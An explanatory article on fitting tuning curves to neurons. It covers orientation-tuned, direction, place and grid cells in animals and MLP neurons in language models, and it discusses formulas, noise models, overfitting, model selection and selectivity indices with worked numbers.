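# Fitting Tuning Curves to Neurons, from the Brain to Language Models

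## What is a tuning curve, and what would one be for a language model neuron?

A tuning curve is a graph of a neuron's average response against one property of its input. In the classic case, the neuron is in the visual cortex of a cat or monkey, the property is the angle of a line on a screen, and the response is the neuron's firing rate, which is the number of electrical pulses, or spikes, it sends per second. Neuroscientists have drawn such graphs for decades and fitted formulas to them. More recently, researchers have begun to do the same with artificial neurons in language models, where the property might be the size of a number in a text.

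The term "tuning" comes from radio, where a receiver tuned to one station picks up a narrow band of frequencies. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare this to a cell that responds to a narrow band of angles. The term is unrelated to fine-tuning, which means training a finished language model further. Measuring a tuning curve does not change the network.

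### An average over everything else

Write r for the response and s for the chosen property. The tuning curve is

f(s) = E[r | s],

the mean response given that s has a certain value. If the curve is flat, the neuron is untuned to s. The experimenter picks s, as *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) points out, so a curve describes a neuron with respect to somebody's choice of variable. The same cell has another curve for every other variable, and it may well respond to several of them (neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity).

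Whatever is not s goes into the average. If u stands for all the rest, then

f(s) = Σ E[r | s, u] · p(u | s), summed over u.

Because of the second factor, the curve depends on both the neuron and the circumstances that happened to accompany each value of s in the data. Suppose a language model neuron responds with 4 to the digit "7" and 0 to the word "seven". In a sample with equal numbers of each, its tuning curve at seven has the value 2, a response that no text in the sample produces.

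Real cells do this too. Grid cells, described below, fire at certain places in a room, and researchers had thought that the "pure" ones did not respond to the direction the animal faces. Gerlei, Passlack and colleagues (2020), in *Grid cells are modulated by local head direction*, found that each patch of firing has its own set of preferred headings. A map of firing against place averages over heading, so it can't show these preferences. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* cites studies reporting that contrast, movement and the state of the brain can also scale a tuning curve up, shift its peak or widen it.

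In a brain, identical images also give very different spike counts from one showing to the next, with a variance roughly proportional to the mean, as *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* describes for the primary visual cortex (V1). The standard model is the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Under this model, a cell that averages 16 spikes has a standard deviation of 4, so a mean estimated from five showings has a standard error of about 1.8 spikes. According to Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, the causes of this variation include noise inside the nervous system and features of the stimulus that s leaves out.

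A language model has only the second kind of scatter. Apart from rounding errors, each neuron takes the same value every time the model runs on the same text, so all the scatter around its tuning curve comes from u. Repeating a text therefore adds no information, and the experimenter needs many different texts for each value of s.

### Four kinds of cell and the shapes they give

An orientation-tuned cell in V1 fires most for an edge at one angle, its preferred orientation, and less as the edge turns away from it. Its tuning curve has one bump, and the orientation axis is a circle because an edge rotated by 180 degrees has the same orientation as before.

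A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces one particular direction, wherever it stands. Its tuning curve also has a single bump on a circle, but this circle spans the full 360 degrees.

A place cell fires when the animal enters one region of its surroundings. Here s is the animal's position, given by two coordinates, and the tuning curve is a two-dimensional bump over that region.

A grid cell fires in many regions of the same floor, and these regions form a hexagonal lattice. Jeffery (2023), in *Symmetries and asymmetries in the neural encoding of 3D space*, recalls that no model of spatial coding at the time had predicted this pattern.

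Orientation tuning goes back to work by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in 1959. *Brain and Immune System Part II* dates place cells to 1971, head-direction cells to 1990 and grid cells to 2005. A cell whose tuning curve has a single bump responds equally to an edge ten degrees to the left of its preferred angle and one ten degrees to the right. Telling the two edges apart takes several cells, which is the simplest case of a population code.

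### The first tuning curves in an artificial network

The method reached artificial networks through vision models. In 2020, interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, studied ten neurons that seemed to detect curved edges. The neurons were in one layer of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The researchers measured how each neuron's response changed with the orientation of the curve, and found a roughly Gaussian bump for each, centred on a different angle. Each neuron started responding where the previous one stopped, and together they covered all orientations except for a few gaps, which other neurons partly filled.

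Then they drew their own stimuli, as visual neuroscientists do. Simple drawn curves raised a neuron's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over the photographs. This is good evidence that the neuron was responding to curvature itself rather than to something that tends to come with curves, such as clock faces. The drawings also showed that tiny changes in angle or curvature could move the response by several standard deviations, so the smooth bump was partly a product of averaging.

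A neuron one layer further on is the more instructive case, I would say, for anyone who trusts a clean plot.

The neuron looked like a detector of upward curves, with unexplained extra responses at two other orientations. The photographs that activated it most strongly showed the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. The responses had been measured correctly, but orientation was the wrong variable to plot them against.

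### What there is to measure in a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it carries a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as a pair of blocks that read from the stream and add their results back to it. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each token separately and contains the neurons.

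An MLP neuron in the simplest design takes three steps:

1. It multiplies the residual stream x (after a rescaling) by its input weights, which gives one number, the pre-activation z = x · w_in.
2. It passes z through a fixed nonlinear function g, which gives the activation n = g(z). A common choice in older networks is ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero.
3. It adds n times its output weights w_out to the residual stream.

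A language model neuron's activation is the closest equivalent of a firing rate. To draw a tuning curve over numbers, a researcher writes many texts containing each number, runs the model on them, records the neuron's activation at a chosen token, and averages the activations for each number. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured such curves in 17 models, with separate curves for digits ("17") and spelled-out words ("seventeen") to test whether the neurons responded to the quantity or just the token.

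The comparison with firing rates breaks down at zero. A cell can't fire fewer than zero times, but many recent models, the Llama and Qwen families among them, use a gated design called SwiGLU, whose output can be strongly negative. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain, such a neuron has two sets of input weights and so two values before the final product, a gate value and a linear value:

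activation = Swish(x_gate) · x_in, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

With a gate value of 3 and a linear value of −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output direction from the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of w_in and w_out together doesn't change what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The flip does turn the neuron's tuning curve upside down, so a dip is as meaningful as a bump, and a search for peaks alone would miss half of the tuned neurons.

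Small negative activations also carry part of the signal, so rounding them to zero before fitting a tuning curve would lose information. Smooth activation functions such as Swish turn negative pre-activations into small negative outputs, where ReLU would output zero. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) clamped only the negative pre-activations in a small group of neurons, and this damaged the model's grammar far more than control interventions did.

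Tuning curves can also be fitted to units other than neurons. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any single number that a network computes from its input as a unit. The main alternative to the neuron is the learned feature, which usually comes from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few active at a time (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Researchers turned to these dictionaries because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. However, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features.

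### Why a formula and not a label

Researchers usually describe a language model neuron with a phrase. For example, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describe a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B as making words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". They support this description by showing that the model's predictions change when the group is removed. A phrase may be enough to describe a rule of grammar.

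For a quantity it is not enough. "Fires on numbers" leaves open whether 7 gets a larger response than 70. Compare a Gaussian bump with its peak at 30, a height of 4 and a width of 5:

f(s) = 4 · exp(−(s − 30)² / 50).

This tuning curve predicts an activation of 4.0 at 30, 2.4 at 35, 0.5 at 40 and almost zero at 300. Any of these predictions could be wrong, including those for numbers not used to fit the curve.

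Labels can also be wrong, and weak tests can miss this. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to pets. If people see only the images that activate it, the label "animal" fits as well as "pet". If the test checks only that the neuron responds whenever the label applies, "dog" passes too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 explanations written by GPT-4 more strictly and found a mean F1 score of 0.56 out of a maximum of 1, where F1 penalises both misses and false alarms.

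Words do better in some places than others. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkey visual neurons,

In *Letting the neural code speak*, 96.1% of cells in area V4 had a description whose generated image scored above the 95th percentile of responses, compared with 8.8% for unrelated images. The results were weaker in V1, where 43% of the cells tested for suppression had no effective description of what suppresses them. V1 also contains orientation-tuned cells, which a formula with a few parameters describes well.

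### Scoring a fitted curve

Suppose a neuron has these average activations for the numbers 1 to 5 in two sets of texts, one used for fitting and one held out. The last two rows give the predictions of two formulas fitted to the first set.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for fitting | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Held-out data | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Straight line | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
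| Fourth-degree polynomial | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The usual score is the variance explained, R², which is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the data from their mean. A perfect fit scores 1, and a formula that always predicts the mean scores 0. On the data used for fitting, the line scores 0.64 and the polynomial scores 1, since with five free parameters it can pass through any five points. On the held-out data, the line scores 0.64 again, but the polynomial scores −0.4, which is worse than predicting the mean. The polynomial has fitted chance variation in the first sample, a problem called overfitting that shows up only in the held-out score.

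The fraction of variance explained depends on which responses the formula is compared with. In *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, the score compares the formula with the cell's average response at each orientation, and 457 of 675 units pass a threshold of 0.5. A formula can match those averages closely and still predict single responses badly, because averaging removes most of the scatter. The score also depends on how many parameters the formula has. V4 cells tuned to the orientation of curves are the biological counterpart of the InceptionV1 neurons, and *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* reports an R² above 0.7 in all 417 cells with significant tuning. The formula has six free parameters and the experiment used only eight orientations, so the formula was unlikely to fit badly.

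One way to judge whether an R² of 0.64 is good is to shuffle the responses across the numbers, which breaks any real relation between them, and refit the line. Five responses can be shuffled across five numbers in 120 ways, and the resulting 120 scores form a null distribution. The best straight line reaches an R² of 0.64 or more for 16 of these shuffles, so the fit to the first sample is unremarkable. The held-out score is harder to reach by chance, at 8 shuffles in 120, because the line's slope is already fixed.

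Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, applied the same idea to 794 mouse neurons. They randomised each cell's spike train, computed a score for head-direction tuning, and used the 99th percentile of the shuffled scores, 0.24, as the threshold. In the real data, 154 cells scored above the threshold, compared with about eight expected by chance.

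The same bar would be far too low for a search through a language model. Gemma-2-2B, a small model, has 239,616 MLP neurons, so about 2,400 would clear a 99th percentile threshold by chance. Picking the best-looking neurons and reporting their scores on the same data is overfitting by selection, even if nobody has fitted any parameters. Wu and colleagues measured how much this inflates the scores. They chose single neurons for their selectivity to a concept and scored them by the gap between the neuron's responses with and without the concept, in units of the responses' spread. The gap was about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons but about 2 on held-out data, where for several concepts the chosen neuron did worse than neurons chosen for made-up concepts.

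## How is a curve fitted to an orientation-tuned cell, and when does it overfit?

The experimenter first shows the cell a grating, a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes that drifts across the part of the screen to which the cell responds. The experimenter repeats this several times at each of several angles and counts the cell's spikes each time. The experimenter then chooses a formula with a few free parameters, and a computer searches for the parameter values that bring the formula's predictions closest to the counts.

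A common choice is the von Mises function, the counterpart of a Gaussian bump on a circle:

r(θ) = b + A · exp{κ[cos 2(θ − θ0) − 1]}.

Here r(θ) is the predicted firing rate for a grating at angle θ. The bump peaks at the preferred orientation θ0. The baseline b is roughly the rate far from the peak, and A is the height of the bump above it, so the peak rate is b + A. A larger κ makes the bump narrower. The 2 inside the cosine makes the curve repeat every 180 degrees, as orientation does. Some cells also respond differently to opposite directions of drift, and researchers fit these cells with two bumps 180 degrees apart. *Cortical direction selectivity increases from the input to the output layers* (2025) gives each bump its own height and width, for six parameters in all.

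An example cell has b = 2, A = 20, κ = 2 and θ0 = 90°, and the experimenter shows it each of eight angles five times, for one second each time. If the spikes follow a Poisson distribution, the rates and the standard errors of the measured averages, in spikes per second, are as follows.

| Angle | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° | 112.5° | 135° | 157.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 13.1 | 22.0 | 13.1 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
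| Standard error | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

### What counts as the closest curve

The older and simpler method is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the data and the curve. The alternative is maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. For Poisson spikes this means maximising

log L = Σ (n · log λ − λ) + constant,

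where n is the count in one showing, λ is the count that the curve predicts for it, and the sum runs over all showings.

Fitting by least squares amounts to assuming Gaussian noise, as Cronin, Stevenson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling and Markov Chain Monte Carlo Sampling for Tuning-Curve Analysis*. Plain least squares also assumes the same amount of noise at every angle, which is wrong for spike counts. In the example, the curve predicts 110 spikes over the five showings at 90°. If the cell fires 120, the Poisson log-likelihood is 0.4 lower than for a perfect prediction. At 0° the curve predicts about 12 spikes, and if the cell fires 22, the log-likelihood is 3.3 lower. Least squares treats these misses as equally bad because both are ten spikes.

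The Poisson assumption can fail too. Wu and Van Hooser (2025), in *Bayesian estimation of orientation and direction tuning captures parameter uncertainty*, fitted the noise as a function of the mean response in several sets of recordings. The noise grew with the mean in most sets, but it hardly changed in one class of inhibitory neuron in mice, so plain least squares would have suited those cells. It seems sensible to plot the noise against the mean response before choosing what to minimise.

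### Few points fix the width

Setting the exponential to one half gives the half-width of the bump at half its height:

half-width = ½ · arccos(1 − ln 2 / κ).

For κ = 2 the half-width is 24.6°, about one step between tested angles, so only three of the eight points lie above half-height. Five showings still give a decent fit here. The curvature of the Poisson likelihood around its maximum implies standard errors of about 1.8° for the preferred orientation and 2.5° for the half-width. These errors are close to a best case, because the formula is exactly right and a tested angle falls on the peak.

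Suppose a cell is more narrowly tuned, with κ = 8 and a half-width of 12°, and its preferred orientation falls midway between two tested angles. With b and A as before, it fires 12.9 spikes per second at each of those two angles and between 2.0 and 2.1 at the other six. But a curve with κ = 16 and A = 36.8 also predicts 12.9 at the two angles and 2.0 at the other six. The two curves differ by less than 0.15 spikes per second at every tested angle, yet one peaks at 22 spikes per second and the other at 39. Telling them apart requires testing more angles, because repeating the same eight would barely help. Adding test values is much easier for a language model unit tuned to numbers than for a cell in a live animal.

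Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, fitted Gaussian bumps to simulated cells and showed how the fits can go wrong when the parameters are unrestricted. In one fit, the bump was so narrow that it passed almost exactly through two points. In another, the peak was far above any measured response. A third matched the data well but had a deeply negative baseline with two huge bumps on top, which makes no physical sense. To prevent such fits, they restrict the parameters. For example, the bump's height can't exceed three times the largest measured response, and its standard deviation can't be less than half the step between angles. They also start the search from several different widths and keep the best result.

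These limits prevent absurd fits, but they can also determine the result. With steps of 22.5°, the limit on the standard deviation rules out half-widths below about 13°, which would exclude the true curve of the narrow cell above. Wu and Van Hooser found the same problem in real data when they reanalyzed recordings from 262 neurons in young ferrets. The experiment had used steps of 45°, so the smallest width allowed was 22.5°. Many of the least-squares fits gave exactly that value, so a histogram of the widths would largely reflect the limit.

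Tzvetanov (2016), in a commentary on Mazurek and colleagues' paper of the same title, would rather settle the matter before the experiment. He doubts that bumps with a full width at half-height of 45° or less can easily be measured in steps of 22.5°, because only two or three points then determine a formula with at least four parameters. The worked example, at 49°, is just above that limit. Mazurek and colleagues found in simulations that steps of 22.5° with six to eight trials gave fairly good fits, but their simulated cells had a range of widths, and averaging across them can hide poor fits for the narrowest.

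### Eight formulas for the same cells

So far the von Mises formula has been correct by construction, but nobody knows the true formula for a real cell. *Model-Free Estimation of Tuning Curves and Their Attentional Modulation* (Helmer, Kozyrev and colleagues, 2016) examined how much this matters.

The recordings came from 255 cells in the middle temporal area (MT) of four rhesus monkeys, where cells respond to the direction of motion. The monkeys saw one or two patterns of moving dots in the part of the screen that drives the cell. Paired patterns moved in directions 120 degrees apart, so the tuning curve should have two peaks. The two patterns lay side by side for 109 cells and overlapped for the other 146. To find out how attention changes the tuning curve, the experimenters had the monkeys attend either to a point elsewhere or to one of the patterns. They tested 12 directions, 30 degrees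 apart, with few trials for each. The responses were also noisy, with a standard deviation across trials that was typically 38% of the mean in the side-by-side experiments and 72% in the overlapping ones.

Helmer and colleagues fitted eight formulas to every cell. Five were bell shapes, including the von Mises function and a Gaussian wrapped around the circle. The other three were Fourier series (sums of sines and cosines) with five, seven and nine parameters. They called a fit good unless its errors were larger than noise alone would produce in 90% of cases. By this standard, nearly every formula fitted nearly every cell in every condition. With a much stricter threshold, nearly all the formulas still fitted more than 80% of the cells in most conditions.

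To test whether noise was the reason, they simulated cells whose true curve was a known formula and added as much noise as the real cells had. Almost every formula fitted again, so a good fit was not enough to identify the true formula even when there was one.

They then turned to the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter. For least squares it is

AIC = K · ln(S/K) + 2M,

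where K is the number of data points (12 here), S is the sum of squared errors and M is the number of parameters. The formula with the lowest AIC wins. Each of the eight formulas won for some cells. The Gaussian won for only 6 to 15% of them, depending on the condition, and the three Fourier series together won for 72 to 100%.

The penalty for extra parameters is weak when there are only 12 points, so these fits don't show that MT cells lack Gaussian tuning curves. A nine-parameter curve beats a five-parameter one if it roughly halves the squared error, and four unnecessary parameters will often do that by fitting noise. If the five-parameter Fourier series is the true form, with equal Gaussian noise at every direction, the nine-parameter series still wins about 64% of the time. In Helmer and colleagues' tests on artificial cells, the nine-parameter series won most often even when the true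 curves were Gaussian.

A better argument comes from comparing the formulas that have seven parameters each, since they all receive the same penalty. Among these, the Fourier series did not come first on artificial cells with Gaussian tuning, so its success on real cells probably reflects real departures from a Gaussian. This evidence applies to the cells as a group and does not identify the right formula for any one of them.

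A corrected criterion for small samples, AICc, adds 2M(M + 1)/(K − M − 1) to the penalty. With 12 points, this extra penalty is 10 for five parameters and 90 for nine, so to win, the nine-parameter curve has to cut the squared error to about 1/1,500 of the five-parameter curve's. The formulas that won by AICc always had four or five parameters. For the same cells, the two criteria therefore led to formulas from opposite ends of the list.

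### What the choice of formula changed

All eight fits to one example cell looked reasonable, but the position of one peak varied by up to 35 degrees between fits, the other peak by up to 64 degrees and the dip between them by up to 90 degrees. Helmer and colleagues cite Nicholas Swindale's 1998 report that a cell's estimated preferred stimulus depends on the formula used for the fit.

To check the conclusions about attention, they compared features such as peak height between conditions, once with each formula and once with the best formula for each cell. In most comparisons, the difference was significant in all nine analyses or in none. In many others, it was significant with some formulas but not with others. A laboratory that had fitted only one formula could have reported an effect of attention, or no effect, because of the formula it chose.

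Their alternative to fitting a curve is to take each feature directly from the 12 averages. The peak height is the highest average, for example, and the preferred direction is the direction where it occurs. The results mostly agreed with those of the fits. When the patterns were side by side, attention raised the peak for the attended pattern from 0.68 to 0.76 of the cell's maximum response to a single pattern, and lowered the other peak from 0.60 to 0.50. When the patterns overlapped, both peaks grew.

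This removes the choice of formula but not the other difficulties. All angles come in steps of 30 degrees. In the side-by-side experiments, the median width of the bump for a single pattern, measured at 75% of its height, was 90 degrees by the direct method and about 62 degrees by the best fits. The highest of 12 noisy averages also tends to lie above the true peak.

Helmer and colleagues also tested each of the 12 directions in every cell, and found a significant effect of attention in at least one direction for 60% of the cells in the side-by-side experiments and 50% in the overlapping ones. Many of these effects could be due to chance, because twelve independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive in up to 46% of unaffected cells. The better evidence is that 7% and 10% of cells had significant effects in four or more directions, which chance would produce in about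 0.2%.

The assumed form of the curve can determine which cells count as tuned. In *Angular and linear speed cells in the parahippocampal circuits*, Spalla, Treves and Boccara (2022) tested 1,436 rat neurons for tuning to running speed. They found 277 tuned cells with a score for straight-line relations, and 551 with a model that divided speed into bands and allowed any shape. Of the cells found only by the second method, only 8% had a preferred speed and about a fifth fired less as the rat ran faster. The rest had no simple shape or fell just short of the threshold for the straight-line score.

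### Cross-validation and Bayesian fitting

Cross-validation tests each formula on held-out trials instead of penalizing it for its number of parameters. The experimenter fits the formula to some of the trials, scores it on the others, and repeats this with different trials held out.

If the held-out trials use the same eight angles as the fit, they can't separate the two narrow curves described earlier, because those curves agree at all eight. Holding out a whole angle would test the shape between the points, but it would also remove a good part of the evidence about the width. The scores are also noisy when there is little data. With five showings per angle, leaving out one showing of each means scoring the curve on eight single counts, and a single count at the peak of the worked example has a standard deviation of 4.7 spikes.

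Bayesian fitting keeps every curve compatible with the data, each with its probability, instead of a single best one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of parameters given the data is proportional to the likelihood multiplied by the prior, which is the probability the experimenter gave those parameters beforehand. Cronin and colleagues sample the parameters with a random walk. At each step, the computer proposes a small change to a parameter. It accepts any change that makes the parameters more probable, and accepts any other change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. In the long run, the walk visits each region of parameter values in proportion to its probability. The 95% interval for the width is the range that remains after dropping the lowest and highest 2.5% of the visited widths.

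Cronin and colleagues compared the Bayesian method with the bootstrap, which redraws the trials at random with replacement, refits the curve each time and measures how much the parameters vary. On simulated cells with 128 observations, the two gave very similar error margins. The Bayesian method recovered the true curve better with 48 observations, and especially with 16. Its advantage over plain maximum likelihood also disappeared after about 40 trials, the size of the worked example.

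The same approach can compare formulas. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two formulas give to the data, each averaged over all the parameter values its prior allows. A flexible formula can produce many curves that fit badly, and these lower its average, so no separate penalty is necessary. On simulated cells, choosing by Bayes factor or by cross-validated likelihood gave the correct formula after 100 trials. In recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, with 414 trials, the Bayes factor for a cosine curve over a flat line was more than 100 for one cell and above 10 for another, which Cronin and colleagues call only "possibly tuned".

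The Bayes factor depends on the prior even when the fitted curve doesn't. If the experimenter doubles the range of heights that a formula allows, and the data rule out all the added heights, the formula's average probability halves. Cronin and colleagues used flat priors in their examples and say that anyone with a more specific prior must justify it. All these probabilities are also relative to the formulas tried. If none of them is right, the method can still return a narrow interval around a meaningless width.

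Computing time used to be another obstacle, but Wu and Van Hooser can now evaluate about 230 million parameter combinations for each spiking cell in less than a minute on a laptop with a graphics processor. They prefer this to least squares with the bootstrap because it doesn't need the artificial floor on the width. In their simulations, though, four directions gave poor estimates and at least eight were needed. Even with eight, the width remained uncertain. The method shows how large that uncertainty is, but reducing it would require more angles or trials.

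### Why an untuned cell looks tuned

Many studies want only the strength of a cell's tuning and use an index instead of a fitted curve. The traditional one is the orientation index,

OI = (R_pref − R_orth) / R_pref,

where R_pref is the largest average response and R_orth is the response at right angles to it. It should run from 0 for an untuned cell to 1 for a perfectly selective one. In practice an untuned cell rarely scores 0, because one of its averages has to be the largest and the experimenter labels it "preferred". Suppose a cell fires 5 spikes per second at every orientation, and the experimenter shows eight orientations five times for one second each. The largest average will be about 6.4 and the one at right angles about 4.8, so the index will be about 0.25. Mazurek and colleagues give an example of an untuned simulated cell, with stronger noise, that scores 0.58.

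A better index uses all the responses. Draw an arrow for each orientation, with the response as its length and twice the orientation as its angle, so that orientations 90 degrees apart point in opposite directions. Then add the arrows and divide by the total response:

L = |Σ R(θ) · e^(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ).

This is the resultant length, or one minus the circular variance. It is 1 if the cell responds to only one orientation and 0 if it responds equally to all orientations. The cell in the worked example has L = 0.53.

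Mazurek and colleagues simulated cells with known selectivity, using ten trials each and a lot of noise. The OI of untuned cells ranged from slightly below 0 to almost 0.5, while their L stayed close to 0. A measured OI of 0.5 could come from a cell whose true OI was between about 0.1 and 0.8.

However, L is biased upwards too, and the size of the bias is easy to work out. If a cell is untuned, each of its N spikes adds an arrow of length 1 in a random direction. The sum is a random walk in the plane, and its average length after N steps is √(πN)/2. Dividing by N gives

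expected L ≈ 0.886 / √N.

This is 0.14 for 40 spikes and 0.04 for 400, so a drug that only made untuned cells fire a tenth as often would appear to triple their selectivity. The formula assumes Poisson spikes. If the variance of the counts is twice their mean, the bias is larger by a factor of √2. Under the Poisson assumption, (N·L² − 1)/(N − 1) corrects for the bias, since its average is 0 for an untuned cell whatever the number of spikes.

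Even a noise-free index can mislead. Tzvetanov objects that these indices mix several properties of the curve. If the cell in the worked example gains 10 spikes per second of background firing and its bump stays the same, L falls from 0.53 to 0.24 and OI from 0.89 to 0.61. A reader who saw only the indices might think the tuning had broadened. Tzvetanov therefore wants researchers to report the fitted baseline, height and width first.

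Mazurek and colleagues test whether a cell is tuned at all by computing one summed arrow for each round of showings and checking whether the average arrow differs from zero (Hotelling's T² test). Averaging the arrows rather than their lengths avoids the bias, because noise points in all directions and cancels out, while lengths are always positive and can't cancel. The researchers report a preferred angle or width only for cells that pass the test.

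Tzvetanov compared this with an F-test of whether a fitted bump reduces the squared error by more than its extra parameters would by chance. In his simulations the F-test detected far more of the weakly tuned cells, but it had an advantage because he fitted the same formula that had generated the data. The standard F-test is also only approximate here, because a bump of zero height has no position or width to estimate. Shuffling the trial labels gives a threshold without that approximation, and the shuffled scores contain the same upward bias as the real ones. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026) uses this method for its selectivity indices.

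## How are place cells and grid cells mapped, scored and classified?

Place cells are in the hippocampus, and grid cells are in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex (MEC). To map either kind, researchers usually let a mouse or rat forage for scattered food in a box while they record its position and the cell's spikes. They then calculate the cell's firing rate for each small patch of floor. This rate map is the cell's tuning curve for position. In an orientation experiment, the researcher tests perhaps eight angles and chooses how often to show each one, whereas position has hundreds of possible values and the animal chooses which to visit.

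### From spikes to a rate map

The rate in a patch, or bin, is the number of spikes the cell fired there divided by the time the animal spent there:

λ_i = n_i / t_i.

In *Visual cue-related activity of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex during navigation*, Kinkhabwala, Gu and colleagues (2020) recorded mice in a box 50 cm square and divided it into 400 bins, each 2.5 cm square. A ten-minute session averages 1.5 seconds per bin, so a cell that fires 2 spikes per second produces three spikes in a typical bin, with a Poisson error of 58%. A raw rate map estimates a separate firing rate for each bin, so it is in effect a model with 400 free parameters, and it overfits badly.

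Smoothing reduces this error. Kinkhabwala and colleagues replace each bin's value with a weighted average over the 5 × 5 block of bins around it, using weights from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one bin. This reduces the noise about as much as a plain average of 12 bins would, so the 58% error falls to about 17%.

Smoothing also flattens real firing fields. A Gaussian field with a standard deviation of 5 cm loses about a fifth of its height, and one with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm loses nearly half. It makes noise look more like a field too, because it spreads a few stray spikes into a soft-edged blob.

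Uneven coverage also causes errors. Suppose a cell fires 10 spikes while the animal spends 10 seconds in one bin, and one spike during 0.3 seconds in the next. The rates are 1 and 3.3 spikes per second, which average 2.2. Dividing the total spikes by the total time gives 11/10.3, or about 1.1, which is much closer to the rate from the longer visit. Kinkhabwala and colleagues therefore smooth the spike counts and the times separately before dividing, and leave a bin blank if the animal spent less than 0.3 seconds there.

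### Formulas for the two kinds of map

The usual formula for a place cell is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one for each firing field. Wu, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation*, write it as

λ(s) = Σ A_k · exp(−|s − c_k|² / 2σ_k²), summed over the fields k,

where s is the animal's position and A_k, c_k and σ_k are the height, centre and width of field k. The number of spikes in a short time T follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ(s)·T. With a height of 10 spikes per second and a width of 10 cm, the formula predicts 6.1 spikes per second at 10 cm from the centre, 1.4 at 20 cm and 0.1 at 30 cm.

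A place cell typically has one field in a small, simple box, but often has several in a large environment. Each field adds four parameters to the formula, including two for its centre. With enough fields, the formula can reproduce any map, including its noise, so it makes sense to choose the number of fields using held-out data, for the same reasons as with orientation curves. The formula also assumes that fields are round and that the cell is silent between them.

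For an ideal grid cell, *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* gives a sum of three cosines:

r(s) = Σ cos(k_a · s − φ_a), for a = 1, 2, 3.

Each cosine forms parallel stripes across the floor. The three sets of stripes run in directions 60 degrees apart, and the cell fires most where crests from all three sets cross. If neighbouring fields are 50 cm apart, the stripes in each set repeat every 43 cm. The sum of the cosines ranges from −1.5 to 3, so predicting firing rates also requires a baseline and a scale.

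To classify cells, researchers more often compute a number from each cell's rate map than fit these formulas to every cell and compare the held-out scores. They call the cell a place cell or grid cell if the number is high enough.

### Spatial information

For place cells the usual number is spatial information, a measure that William Skaggs and colleagues introduced in 1993:

I = Σ p_i · (λ_i/λ̄) · log₂(λ_i/λ̄).

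p_i is the share of time the animal spends in bin i, λ_i is the cell's firing rate in that bin, and λ̄ is its average rate over the session. The unit is bits per spike.

Suppose a cell fires evenly in one sixteenth of the floor and nowhere else, and the animal visits all parts equally. The rate inside the field is 16 times the average, so I = (1/16) · 16 · log₂16 = 4 bits. A spike narrows the animal's position from sixteen equal areas to one, as the answers to four yes-or-no questions would.

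The score also has a simple formula for a Gaussian field that lies well inside a floor of area F. It is log₂(F / 2πeσ²), which gives 2.5 bits for a field with σ = 10 cm in a box one metre square. The score doesn't depend on the field's height, so a cell that peaks at 2 spikes per second scores the same as one that peaks at 20.

The score depends on where the animal spends its time. If the animal is in the sixteenth of the floor where the first cell fires half the time, the firing rate there is only twice the average and the score falls from 4 bits to 1, even though the cell responds to each place as before.

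A bigger problem is that random spikes score well. Take 100 equally visited bins and a cell that fires ten spikes in the whole session, at random, in ten different bins. In each of those bins the rate is ten times the average, so

I = 10 · (1/100) · 10 · log₂10 = 3.3 bits.

This cell has no tuning, yet it scores almost as high as the perfect one above. Its score of 3.3 bits is the lowest that ten spikes can get on this map, because the score goes up if two of the spikes fall in the same bin.

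The bias shrinks as spikes accumulate. For an untuned Poisson cell with N spikes and B equally visited bins, 2N · ln 2 · I is the standard likelihood-ratio statistic for comparing the map with a flat one. With plenty of spikes in each bin its average is B − 1, which gives

expected I ≈ (B − 1) / (2N · ln 2).

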